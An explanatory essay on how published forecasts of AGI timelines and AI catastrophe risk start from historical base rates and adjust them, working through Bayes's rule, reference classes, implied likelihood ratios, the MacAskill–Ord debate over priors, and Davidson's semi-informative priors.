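# How published AI forecasts adjust historical base rates for new evidence

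## Base rates, odds and the forecasts examined

A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred in a set of comparable past cases. Several published forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) start with a historical frequency or trend, such as how often ambitious research programmes have reached their goal, how fast the world economy has grown over twelve thousand years, or how often species die out. The forecasters then adjust this figure for something they know about AI. Their conclusions depend largely on the size of the adjustment, and elementary probability theory offers a way to check whether the evidence justifies it.

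A story about a school textbook illustrates most of the terms used here. In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman assembled a team in Israel to write a high-school curriculum on judgment and decision making. As he recounts in *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the team had met weekly for about a year when he asked each member to write down how long a finished draft would take. The answers clustered around two years. Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, about other teams that had started from scratch. Fox estimated that about 40% of them had never finished, and he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years. He ranked Kahneman's team slightly below the average of those teams, and the book took another eight years to finish.

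Fox's other teams form a reference class, the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a base rate. Their base rate of failure was 40%. A prior is the probability given to a claim before taking a particular piece of evidence into account. For someone who knows only that this is another curriculum project, the prior probability that the team will fail is also 40%. Fox's low opinion of the team's skills is evidence that raises this probability to somewhat above 40%. The updated probability is called the posterior, and it serves as the prior for the next piece of evidence.

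### Bayes's rule in odds form

Fox adjusted by feel. Bayes's rule, which goes back to the eighteenth-century cleric Thomas Bayes, gives the size of the adjustment exactly, and it is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a 40% chance of failure means odds of 40 to 60, or 2/3. The strength of the evidence is its likelihood ratio: how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Then

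> posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of the teams that gave up had missed their first deadline, compared with 30% of the teams that finished. If a new team misses its first deadline, the likelihood ratio is 60/30 = 2, so the odds that it will give up rise from 2/3 to 4/3, and the probability rises from 40% to 4/7, or about 57%. Counting teams gives the same result: out of 100 teams, 24 of the 40 that give up and 18 of the 60 that finish miss the first deadline, so 24 of the 42 teams that miss it give up.

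The ratio compares how often failed and successful teams missed the deadline. If 60% of the successful teams had also missed it, the ratio would be 1 and the news would give no reason to change the forecast, however well it fitted a story of impending failure. Likewise, a year of rapid progress in AI is evidence that a milestone will come early only to the extent that such a year would be less likely if the milestone were far off.

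The effect of a likelihood ratio also depends on the starting probability. A ratio of 10 lifts a probability of 1% to about 9%, and one of 50% to about 91%. A forecaster can multiply the ratios for successive pieces of evidence if each ratio is worked out with the earlier evidence taken as known. Otherwise, any information the pieces share counts twice. If a forecaster publishes the prior and posterior probabilities but no ratio, a reader can divide the posterior odds by the prior odds to get the implied likelihood ratio.

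### The outside view and the inside view

Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky called the two ways of thinking in the textbook story the inside view and the outside view. The team members took the inside view, reasoning from the details of their own case, such as the chapters already written and the time those had taken. Fox's figures gave the outside view, which is based on the record of comparable cases. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) traced over-optimistic forecasts in organisations to the inside view, because it ties predictions to plans and scenarios. Kahneman called the accuracy of Fox's figures a fluke and did not count it as evidence for the outside view. He argued more generally that the outside view puts a forecaster in roughly the right region if the reference class is a good one.

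In Bayesian terms, the outside view most naturally supplies the prior, and the inside view supplies the evidence that updates it. The prior can be the more radical of the two. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, compares an inside view of the world economy, in which slowing population growth holds total growth to 2.5% a year or less, with an outside view based on a model fitted to world output since 10,000 BCE. Growth over that period sped up as the economy got larger, and the model extrapolates this pattern to an explosion of output within this century.

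People have also come to use the term "outside view" loosely. In *Taboo "Outside View"*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2021) listed things he had heard called an outside view, including reference classes, extrapolating trends, deferring to expert surveys, and distrusting a claim because it sounds like science fiction. One well-known model of AI timelines appeared on both this list and his list of inside views. Kokotajlo guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class, and he proposed giving up the term. A later reviewer of the post thought this went too far because asking people what they mean would be enough, and another commenter still found a real distinction between reasoning from patterns and reasoning from mechanisms. That seems right, but Kokotajlo's complaint matters when a forecast gives a number, because someone who merely finds a claim too strange to believe should not get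 the credibility of a forecaster who can show a count of past cases.

### Why comparable cases are hard to find for AI

Any single case belongs to many classes. An aircraft can be grouped with all aircraft, with others of its model or with the rest of its airline's fleet, and the crash rate differs between those groups. An air safety analyst has thousands of flights to count in each group, but a forecaster of human-level AI has no earlier arrivals to count and must decide whether to class it as a technology, a research goal, a new intelligent species or a threat to human survival.

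The choice of reference class can affect a forecast more than all later adjustments for evidence. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected reference classes for the risk that superhuman AI causes human extinction. One class holds species that faced a newly arrived and far more capable species, such as the large animals that died out soon after humans reached their lands. Its weighted average extinction rate over fifty years is 6.7%. Another class holds recognised threats to humanity, including asteroids, supernovae and biological weapons. Its weighted average is about 0.005%, more than a thousand times lower. Across all his classes, the priors for extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. A forecaster who started with the lowest prior would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2,000 to reach the highest.

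Critics call the resulting argument "reference-class tennis" because each side picks the class that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which comparison a high or low estimate depends on. His own results support the second point, since the high figures depend on what humans did to other animals. The first point is harder to apply. In his post, Kokotajlo holds reference classes to a stricter standard than analogies, requiring larger samples and closer resemblance. By that standard, most of the classes proposed for AI are only analogies, even though they are used to produce numerical estimates.

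### What the forecasts are about

The milestone in most of these forecasts is artificial general intelligence (AGI). Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, defined it as software that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Other forecasters define AGI differently. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, treat it as a family of concepts. Some of these require AI to do most economically valuable work, and one requires it to match the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. A related term, transformative AI, means AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Sarma and colleagues also separate the first existence of a capability from its wide use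 and from its visible effect on the economy, so a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 can both be right.

A timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which a stated milestone arrives. People usually quote only its median, the date by which the forecaster gives the milestone a 50% chance of arriving, which doesn't show how the probability is spread across other dates. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Their combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047, that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For other respondents, who were asked about machines that could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, the 50% date was 2116.

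An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so the two milestones should fall close together, and Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap of almost seventy years between them. The answers also depended on how the question was asked. Respondents asked for the year by which the tasks milestone would have a 50% chance of being reached put it 17 years away, while the answers of those asked for probabilities for fixed years implied 34.

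Forecasting platforms need a milestone that someone can check. Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, posed the question on Metaculus, a site that pools its users' predictions. One criterion is that a single system reliably pass a two-hour conversation test with judges who try to identify it as a machine. Manifold has a parallel market with the same title and criterion. In late 2025, the pooled estimate on Metaculus was October 2033 for this question and August 2027 for a "weakly general" system. If an early forecast uses one definition and a later forecast uses another, an apparent change of opinion may only reflect the difference in definitions.

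The forecasts in the table below also differ in this way. Davidson and Roodman rely most heavily on long-run history. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) covers AI alongside natural threats to human survival, and Ord used several reference classes to estimate the scale of the natural threats. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, specialists debated for months with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-run questions. Sarma and colleagues note that the two groups still disagreed substantially about AI at the end. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" model projected when available computing power would reach levels based on estimates of the brain's computing power. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses measurements by the evaluation organisation METR of how long a task AI can complete, based on the time a skilled person would need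 to do it.

| Forecast | Historical starting point | Evidence added | Outcome forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Record of ambitious research goals and transformative technologies | No AGI since 1956; growth in researchers and computing | AGI by 2036 |
| Roodman | World output since 10,000 BCE | Slowing population growth; AI as a possible cause of faster growth | Growth of world output this century |
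| Ord | Rates of natural extinction | Arguments about AI more capable than people | Existential catastrophe from AI within a century |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | Past frequency of catastrophes | Months of debate with specialists | Catastrophe or extinction caused by AI |
| Cotra | Trends in the price and use of computing | Faster progress in algorithms and spending | Date of transformative AI |
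| Grace and colleagues | Answers to the 2022 survey | A year that included ChatGPT and GPT-4 | Date at which machines can outdo people at every task |
| AI Futures Project | Trend in the length of task AI completes | Measurements of newly released models | Date at which AI matches top human experts |

### Three ways to move a base rate

A forecaster can change a probability by updating on evidence, choosing a different reference class or changing the model. Davidson's report contains all three kinds of change.

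Davidson updates on the fact that researchers tried to build AGI from 1956 to 2020 and did not succeed. Each year of failure is a little more probable if AGI is hard than if it is easy, so each one lowers the estimated chance of success in the next year. This update does not change the comparison cases or the structure of the calculation.

A forecaster estimating when AGI will arrive must choose a reference class for it. One option is the class of ambitious but achievable technologies that an established scientific field has set out to create. Another is the class of technologies that transform work and society. Switching from one class to the other changes the forecaster's prior, even if the forecaster has learned nothing new about AI.

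Davidson changes the model by redefining a trial, the unit of effort that might produce AGI. At first a trial is a calendar year. Later it is a given percentage increase in total research effort, or in the computing power behind the largest AI systems. Because both were growing fast, the later definitions put many more trials between 2020 and 2036, which raises the probability of AGI in that period. The growth figures are facts, but they raise the estimate only for someone who accepts that the chance of success depends on effort rather than on time passing.

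Dividing posterior odds by prior odds produces a number whether a forecast changes because of new evidence, a new reference class or a new model. The number measures how strongly an observation favours the claim only when the change comes from new evidence. For a new reference class, it measures the difference between two comparisons, and the proper objection is that the cases in the class are unlike AI. For a new model, the dispute is over whether AI progress works the way the model assumes.

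Choosing a model or a reference class can overlap with updating on evidence. Davidson gives each of several versions of his model an initial weight, then shifts weight away from those that made the failure up to 2020 most surprising, so part of his choice between models is an ordinary update. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) shows that evidence and reference class can overlap completely. About 2.4 million of the 275 million Americans alive on 1 January 2000 died that year, so the prior probability of death for a randomly chosen American is 0.87%. Learning that the person was at least 75 raises the probability to 8.2%, because 57% of those who died were that old, against 5.6% of those who survived, a likelihood ratio of about 10. Starting with people of 75 and over as the reference class also gives 8.2% (about 1.36 million deaths among 16.6 million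 people), because both methods use the same fact. A forecaster who started from the death rate of the old and then multiplied the odds by 10 for age would count that fact twice and put the chance of death at about 47%.

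## Recovering the implied likelihood ratio from a published forecast

To work out how strongly a forecaster responded to new evidence, a reader needs two probabilities for the same claim, one from before the evidence and one from after. Suppose a forecaster put the chance of AGI by the end of 2040 at 30% in January 2022 and at 50% in January 2026.

Both probabilities must use the same definition of AGI and the same deadline. If the definitions differ, the probability may rise only because the later milestone is easier to reach. A forecast for "the next twenty years" runs to 2042 if made in 2022 and to 2046 if made in 2026, so the probability can rise without any news about AI.

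If two probabilities use the same definition and deadline, the implied likelihood ratio is the later odds divided by the earlier odds. A probability of 30% means odds of 3/7, and a probability of 50% means odds of 1, so a move from 30% to 50% implies a likelihood ratio of 7/3, or about 2.3.

### Correcting for elapsed time

The figure of 2.3 is too low, because four years have gone by without AGI. Part of the original 30% was the chance that AGI would arrive before 2026, and she has to give that part up. Write F(t) for the probability that the earlier forecast gave to arrival by date t. Someone who has learned nothing since then, except that AGI has not arrived, should now believe

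> P(AGI by t | not yet) = (F(t) − F(now)) / (1 − F(now))

If her 2022 forecast gave a 5% chance of AGI by January 2026, conditioning on no AGI by then gives a probability of 0.25/0.95, or 26%. The corresponding odds are 0.25/0.70, about 0.36, so reaching even odds requires a likelihood ratio of 2.8.

The same correction applies when a forecast doesn't change. If she had repeated her 30% in 2026, the implied ratio would be 1.2, a small update towards AGI that offset the years that passed without it. The correction also accounts for anything she should have learned from AGI not having appeared, so subtracting a further amount for that would count it twice. It requires the earlier forecast to give a probability for the present date as well as for the deadline, and many forecasts give only one of the two.

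The last step is to consider what evidence could justify the ratio. Suppose the ratio is 2.8 and the evidence is the set of AI models released between 2022 and 2026. If the forecaster thinks models this good had a 70% chance of existing by now in a world where AGI arrives by 2040, she must think they had a 25% chance in a world where it does not. A reader can argue about the 25%, which is usually the harder number to defend. Since no probability exceeds 1, a ratio of 100 requires evidence that had at most a 1% chance of appearing if the claim were false.

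*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. A forecaster who revises a little after every model release risks overreacting, even though each implied likelihood ratio looks modest.

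### When a forecast gives only a median date

Many forecasters publish only a median. They might say, for example, that their date for AGI has moved from 2050 to 2040. No single likelihood ratio corresponds to that change, because "AGI by 2040" and "AGI by 2050" are different claims and the same evidence can have a different likelihood ratio for each. The table shows invented forecasts from one person, made a few weeks apart so that elapsed time does not matter.

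| AGI by the end of | Earlier forecast | Later forecast | Implied likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 10% | 20% | 2.25 |
| 2040 | 35% | 50% | 1.86 |
| 2050 | 50% | 62% | 1.63 |
| 2100 | 75% | 80% | 1.33 |

To calculate a ratio, a reader has to choose a date and find the probability of AGI by then in both distributions. The new median is convenient because the later odds there are 1, so the reader only needs the earlier probability for that date, which was 35% here. Another forecaster could have the same two medians but a narrower earlier distribution, with only a 10% chance of AGI by 2040. Her ratio for that date would be 9.

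A reader can learn more from full distributions. In the table, the probability of arrival by 2030 doubled, while the probability of arrival between 2031 and 2050 rose from 40% to 42%. Within that later period, the probability of arrival in the 2040s fell from 15% to 12%, or 0.8 times its earlier value. The forecaster therefore treated the evidence as 2.5 times as likely if AGI arrives by 2030 as if it arrives in the 2040s. This ratio describes her view of the evidence more clearly than the ten-year shift in her median does.

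A likelihood ratio recovered from a group's median forecast may not match any member's own ratio. Suppose three people give probabilities of 5%, 10% and 40%, and after some news the first moves to 20% while the others stay where they were. The median rises from 10% to 20%, which implies a ratio of 2.25, but the first person's ratio was 4.75 and the others' was 1. If a survey polls different people each time, the median can also move even though no one has changed their mind.

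Averages can mislead in the same way. In *Conditional Trees*, a Forecasting Research Institute study, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked people which future events would change their estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI. They scored how informative each event was for each person, then averaged the scores. They warn that the average size of a group's updates sometimes gives a quite different picture from those scores.

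### Ratios from conditional forecasts

Questions like those in *Conditional Trees* let a reader work out a likelihood ratio before the evidence arrives. Let U be the outcome of interest and c an event that might happen first. The forecaster gives P(U), P(c) and P(U|c), the probability of U if c happens. In the Institute's study, U was the human population falling below 5,000 before 2100, with AI as a proximate cause. One of the events was AI causing large-scale deaths and governments failing to respond effectively.

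Take invented values of 10% for P(U), 20% for P(c) and 30% for P(U|c). Then

> P(c|U) = P(U|c) × P(c) / P(U) = 0.3 × 0.2 / 0.1 = 0.60
>
> P(c|not U) = (1 − P(U|c)) × P(c) / (1 − P(U)) = 0.7 × 0.2 / 0.9 = 0.156

The forecaster thinks the event has a 60% chance of happening if the outcome is going to occur and about a 16% chance if it is not, a ratio of 3.9. Dividing the odds of 30% by the odds of 10% gives the same ratio, because P(c) cancels out. P(c) is still useful for checking whether the forecasts are consistent. If P(U|c) were 60% and the other two numbers were unchanged, P(c|U) would be 120%, so the three forecasts could not all be right.

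A fourth number, P(U|not c), allows another check, because the two conditional forecasts, weighted by the probabilities of c and not c, should average to P(U). In the example, P(U|not c) should be 5%, since 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. People often break this rule without noticing. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* describes a forecaster who starts with 10% for U, thinks through one related event, and finds that her conditional forecasts imply 13%. The post treats the discrepancy as a sign that thinking about the event was informative. Anyone working out a likelihood ratio from her forecasts has to choose which of the two figures to use as the prior.

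*Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) announced a Metaculus format that asks users for the probability of an outcome if an event happens and if it does not. Dividing the first set of odds by the second gives too large a ratio, because it compares the event happening with the event not happening, rather than with not knowing whether it will happen. In the example, the odds of 30% divided by the odds of 5% give 8.1, but a forecaster who learns that the event has happened should multiply the present odds by only 3.9. A reader who also has the probability of the event, P(c), can calculate the present probability of the outcome, P(U), and avoid this mistake.

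Conditional forecasts show how people expect to react, which may differ from how they will react. McCaslin and colleagues proposed checking this as their questions start to resolve in 2030. Their sample was also small, with eight superforecasters answering most of the questions.

There is a limit on how much anyone can expect to change their mind. Someone who puts the probability of U at one in a million can consistently believe there is at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of ever learning something that raises that probability to 0.1%. If the chance were higher, the average of their possible future estimates would be above their present one, and they should already have raised it.

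### The most influential time in history

The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill used a very low prior of this kind to argue that we probably do not live at the most influential time in history. He defines one time as more influential than another if someone who cares about the long-run future would rather give extra resources to a like-minded person living in the first than in the second, to use directly and not to invest. The present century would be a strong candidate if superintelligent AI will soon determine the values that govern the rest of the future, or if humanity is passing through a short period of unusually high extinction risk.

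MacAskill (2019), in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, bases his prior on how long civilisation might last. He takes a trillion years as the end of time and gives civilisation a 0.01% chance of lasting that long, so the expected number of centuries is at least a million. If each century were equally likely to be the most influential, this one would have a one-in-a-million chance. He raises this to 1 in 100,000 by considering only the first tenth of that history. In a later note he called his wording mistaken and restated the prior as 1/n, conditional on civilisation lasting n centuries.

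MacAskill calculates that going from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 would take a Bayes factor (another name for a likelihood ratio) of 10,000. He gets this figure by dividing the probabilities; dividing the odds gives about 11,000. For comparison, he notes that a randomised trial with a p-value of 0.05 gives a factor of around 3 under certain assumptions, and that statisticians regard a factor of 100 as decisive. The case that the present is uniquely influential rests on informal arguments about the future, and he doubts that these are much stronger evidence than the trial.

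He then estimates the ratio directly. If we lived at the most influential time, we would almost certainly see signs of it. But people in many other periods, such as the Reformation or the world wars, could have found similar signs. If just one century in the past 10,000 years would have offered such strong-seeming evidence, the probability of seeing it when the claim is false is about 1%. The ratio is then 100, which raises a prior of 1 in 100,000 to only 1 in 1,000.

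The possibility of faulty reasoning also limits the likelihood ratio. MacAskill compares the claim that our own time is special to dealing a pack of cards in perfect order, which would make anyone suspect that nobody had shuffled it. If people sometimes talk themselves into believing such a claim, a convincing argument for it is not very surprising even when the claim is false. This is a good reason to distrust very large ratios from informal arguments, including those about AI.

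In a footnote, MacAskill puts his probability at 0.1% to 1%, though he says the range feels "very made-up and very unstable". From a prior of 1 in 100,000, that implies a likelihood ratio of about 100 to 1,000. He bases the probability on general features of the present, such as fast economic growth and our early place in history. So he gives those features far more weight than a typical trial, and up to ten times the weight of his direct estimate.

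In the later paper, *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) uses a much lower prior. He considers the claim that we are among the million most influential people who will ever live. With a hundred trillion people to come, the prior is 1 in 100 million, and he says a Bayes factor of 10 million would be needed to reach 1 in 10. The required factor is a thousand times higher than in the post because he changed the claim and the population. A footnote defines the Bayes factor as the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence, divided by the probability of its negation given the evidence. That definition gives the posterior odds, which would be only 1/9 here, but his calculation uses the correct meaning.

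Toby Ord, commenting on the 2019 post, agreed that the evidence probably could not meet MacAskill's standard but objected to the prior. He argued that events such as extinction or a permanent fixing of values can happen only once, so an early one prevents a later one, and the prior should favour early centuries. Ord used Laplace's rule of succession, under which an event that has not occurred in n periods has a 1/(n + 2) chance of occurring in the next. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, which gives about 1 in 2,000. He preferred to count people, because about a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now. That gives about 5%, or 2.5% with a slightly different rule based on the Jeffreys prior.

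| Prior | Probability | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 10% |
|---|---|---|
| MacAskill's paper, counting people | 1 in 100 million | about 11 million |
| MacAskill's post, counting centuries | 1 in 100,000 | about 11,000 |
| Ord, counting centuries | 1 in 2,000 | about 220 |
| Ord, counting people, Jeffreys prior | 2.5% | 4.3 |
| Ord, counting people, Laplace's rule | 5% | 2.1 |

For Ord, one piece of moderately good evidence would be enough. Just by counting people instead of centuries, he changes the odds by a factor of about 100, as much as the evidence MacAskill describes as decisive.

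MacAskill answered that he and Ord were giving priors for different claims. Ord's claim was that a decisive event will happen this century, and MacAskill's was that this is the most influential time ever. Laplace's rule goes wrong when applied to the second claim. It would give the first person ever to live a 50% chance of being the strongest person ever, even if she knew that billions would follow. With exactly three people, the chances of being the most influential add up to 3/4, although one of the three must be the most influential. The result also depends on whether the count starts with the industrial revolution, with our species or with the first mammals.

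Ord conceded that he would not use the rule for such superlatives when the total population is known, and that, counting centuries, it implies only about a 1 in 2,000 chance that the event would not have happened already, which "reflects poorly on the prior". He said the starting date matters less when counting people, because early populations were so small. His main reply was that MacAskill's tiny prior on this century being the most influential would also make extinction this century almost impossible, even after looking at the evidence, because a century that ended in extinction would have a decent chance of being the most influential one.

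Ord seems right about that, and it matters here because AI forecasts are mostly about events. A prior of 1 in 100,000 for living at the most influential time is not a prior for an AI catastrophe. But Ord's 5% is no better supported, and he described the exact formula as mainly an illustration. MacAskill later argued in his paper that the reasons for expecting early people to be influential should be treated as evidence, not included in the prior. Either approach works, as long as someone who starts from Ord's figure does not count our early place in history again as evidence. Mogensen (2022), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, criticised both main arguments in MacAskill's paper and found unresolved ambiguities in its definition of influence.

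### Testing a series of forecasts

When a forecaster publishes many updates, readers can also test whether the updating is rational without knowing what evidence the forecaster saw. The test comes from Augenblick and Rabin's *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (2019). It measures movement as the sum of the squared changes in probability, and uncertainty at probability p as p(1 − p), which is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

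Let p be today's probability and q tomorrow's. The average of q must be p, since a forecaster who expects to move up should do so now. The average of (q − p)² is therefore the average of q² minus p². Uncertainty is p − p² today and q − q² tomorrow, which averages p minus the average of q², so the expected fall in uncertainty is the same amount. No uncertainty is left once the answer is known, so total expected movement is p(1 − p).

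Their example is the chance of two heads from two coin tosses, which starts at 25%. If the first toss is tails, the probability drops to 0% and movement is 1/16. If it is heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, so movement is 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals 0.25 × 0.75.

A single series of forecasts can show that a forecaster moves too much, but only in extreme cases. For a forecaster who starts at 50%, expected movement is at most 0.25. Since movement can't be negative, it can reach 5 at most 5% of the time without pushing the average above that limit. Augenblick and Rabin lower this cutoff from 5 to 2.69 with a sharper argument, and their numerical work suggests that the true cutoff is about 1.31. If someone's probability of AGI by 2040 goes from 30% to 50%, 35%, 55%, 40% and 60%, her total movement is only 0.165.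 That is far below the cutoff of about 2.5 that the sharper argument gives, even though the series looks erratic and she ends less certain than she started. The test uses her published probabilities without the correction for elapsed time, because learning that AGI has not arrived should also move them.

Too little movement in a single series does not show that the forecaster updated wrongly. Augenblick and Rabin imagine a politician who will win unless he makes a gaffe, and who has an even chance of getting through a long campaign without one. If he makes no gaffe, a rational observer's probability that he will win rises from 50% to 100% in tiny steps, and the sum of their squares is close to zero. A forecaster can pass the test despite using a mistaken model of the world, if they respond correctly to that model, or despite overlooking some of the evidence. Passing therefore does not justify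 any particular likelihood ratio.

The test also fails for a series of expected dates. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, but dates have no such bounds, and Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of expected values, however jumpy, is likely under some possible process. An observer would also need to know how uncertain the forecaster was about the date. Medians are worse, because even a rational forecaster can expect hers to move. Suppose she gives a 60% chance to 2030 and 40% to 2100, and is about to learn the answer. Her median is now 2030, but she should expect her new median to be 2058 on average.

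The test is much more useful with many series. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 people who had forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, they moved their forecasts 20% more than their reduction in uncertainty justified, and those who moved a lot on one question tended to do so on others. For sporting events on the betting exchange Betfair, price movement nearly matched the reduction in uncertainty once the researchers had removed very short-lived changes.

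## A prior on AGI from the history of ambitious research

In a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Davidson considers someone who has been isolated since 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference from which most histories date the field of AI. Once a year she learns how much time, labour and computing power researchers have put into AI and whether they have built AGI, but nothing about what AI systems can do. Davidson asks what probability she should have given, at the end of 2020, to AGI by the end of 2036. The 2036 date makes the answer easy to compare with an estimate by Open Philanthropy's chief executive, who in 2016 put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years above 10%.

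People who do know about recent AI systems can use her answer as a prior, as long as that knowledge did not influence it. In the simplest version of the model, each trial is one calendar year of research.

### Laplace's rule

Davidson starts with Laplace's rule of succession, which Ord used in his exchange with MacAskill. Laplace's example was estimating the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow, knowing only that it has risen on each of the past N days. The observed frequency is 100%, but, say, three sunrises do not justify certainty. Laplace assumed that the sun has a fixed but unknown chance of rising each day and that, before any observation, every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Updating on N sunrises then gives a probability of (N + 1)/(N + 2) for the next one. Adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without, and taking the frequency gives the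 same answer.

Researchers failed to build AGI in each of the 64 years from 1957 to 2020, so the rule gives a chance of 1/66 for 2021. If 2021 also passes without AGI, the chance for 2022 is 1/67, and so on. The probability of failure in all sixteen years to 2036 is

> 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 = 0.80

which leaves a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

The same rule gives problematic forecasts when applied from 1956, starting with a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research. The chance of ten failures in a row is 1/2 × 2/3 × … × 10/11 = 1/11, so someone using the rule at Dartmouth would have been 91% confident of AGI within a decade. This figure also depends on the length of a trial, which shouldn't matter. It falls to 83% with two-year trials and rises to 99% with one-month trials. The Jeffreys prior, Ord's other choice, gives 82% with one-year trials.

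Davidson says the problem arises because the rule lowers the probability of AGI only in response to past failures. Before anyone had tried to build AGI, there was already good reason to think it would take more than a year, because ambitious research projects usually do. The rule ignores this, so its estimate starts far too high in 1956 and is still too high after 64 years of updating.

One reader defended the rule in the comments on *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)*, the post that announced the work, by pointing out that the Dartmouth participants were very optimistic and that the length of a trial hardly affects the forecast once several decades have passed. Davidson accepted both points. He took the optimism as some reason to start with a higher chance, but not one as high as 50%.

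### The general model

Davidson keeps Laplace's method of updating and lets the forecaster choose four inputs: the date to start counting trials, the definition of a trial, the probability of success on the first trial, and the number of virtual successes, which controls how quickly failures change the estimate. He named the last input after the imaginary observations in Laplace's rule.

Let p be the unknown chance that a single trial produces AGI. The forecaster describes her uncertainty about p with a beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. Here α is the number of virtual successes and β the number of virtual failures. Laplace's rule sets both to 1, which makes the curve flat. E(p), the expected value of p, is the forecaster's probability that the next trial will succeed. It equals the share of successes among all observations,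 virtual and real, so after n failed trials

> E(p) = α / (α + β + n)

The first-trial probability is the value before any failures, α/(α + β). Writing γ for its inverse and dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by α gives

> E(p) = 1 / (γ + n/α)

In this form γ measures how hard AGI looked at the start, and n/α is the effect of the failures since then. A small α means that the forecaster learns quickly from failure. If she starts with a first-trial probability of 1/100 and sees fifty failures, her estimate drops to 1/600 if α is 0.1, to 1/150 if α is 1, and to 1/105 if α is 10. Davidson finds the first drop too large, since fifty failures are not very surprising when each trial has a 1% chance of success. He thinks the estimate falls too slowly when α is 10, because it would still be 1/110 after a hundred failures, which had only a 37% chance of happening at 1% per trial. He prefers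 values between 0.5 and 1 and mostly uses 1, which conveniently means that the forecaster starts out expecting a 50% chance of success within γ − 1 trials.

His central case has a first-trial probability of 1/300, so γ = 300, with α = 1 and n = 64. The chance of AGI in 2021 is then 1/(300 + 64) = 1/364, and the chance of failure is 363/364. Each further failure adds 1 to the denominator:

> P(no AGI from 2021 to 2036) = 363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379
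>
> P(AGI by 2036) = 1 − 363/379 = 4.2%

For any other first-trial probability 1/γ, the same steps give a 16/(γ + 79) chance of AGI by 2036. Epoch AI's guide to the model, *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), mistakenly gives the model's result, 4%, as Davidson's best guess for the first-trial probability. A first-trial probability of 4% would put the chance of AGI by 2036 at 15%.

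The other inputs matter less. With γ at 300, raising α from 0.5 to 10 moves the forecast only from 3.6% to 5.1%. Starting the count in 2000, roughly when a billion dollars could first buy computing power comparable to the brain's, gives 4.8%. Starting in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to automate their work, gives 0.22%, but this treats a year in the Bronze Age as equal to a year of modern research. When Davidson weighted each year by world population, economic growth or technological progress, the seven millennia before 1956 counted as 139 to 220 modern years, and the forecast was about 3%. Defining trials by research effort or computing power changes the forecast more.

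### Four reference classes

There is no set of first years of AGI research from which to count successes, so Davidson infers the first-trial probability from judgements about longer periods. With α = 1, the chance of success within the first n years is n/(γ − 1 + n), so estimating that chance for any one period determines γ, and therefore the first-trial probability.

Davidson gives most weight to ambitious but feasible technologies that an established scientific field has explicitly tried to develop. He lists 11 examples, with a median completion time of 75 years. Taken at face value, that median implies a first-trial probability of 1/76 and a 10% chance of AGI by 2036. But the list leaves out projects that failed, and AGI may be harder than most of the technologies on it. Davidson therefore gives a range of first-trial probabilities. His lower bound is 1/3000, or about a 3% chance of success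 in a century of work. His optimistic estimate is 1/50, or an even chance within about fifty years. His conservative estimate, which he uses in the central case, is about 1/300, based on an assumed 25% chance of success within a century.

The forecast of 4.2% therefore comes from a judgement that a serious field has about a 25% chance of reaching a goal like AGI in its first hundred years. The 11 examples make this plausible, but they cannot show that the figure should be 25% rather than 10% or 40%. Davidson suggests that someone collect the central aims of many scientific fields and count how often the fields achieved them, which would replace the judgement with a proper base rate.

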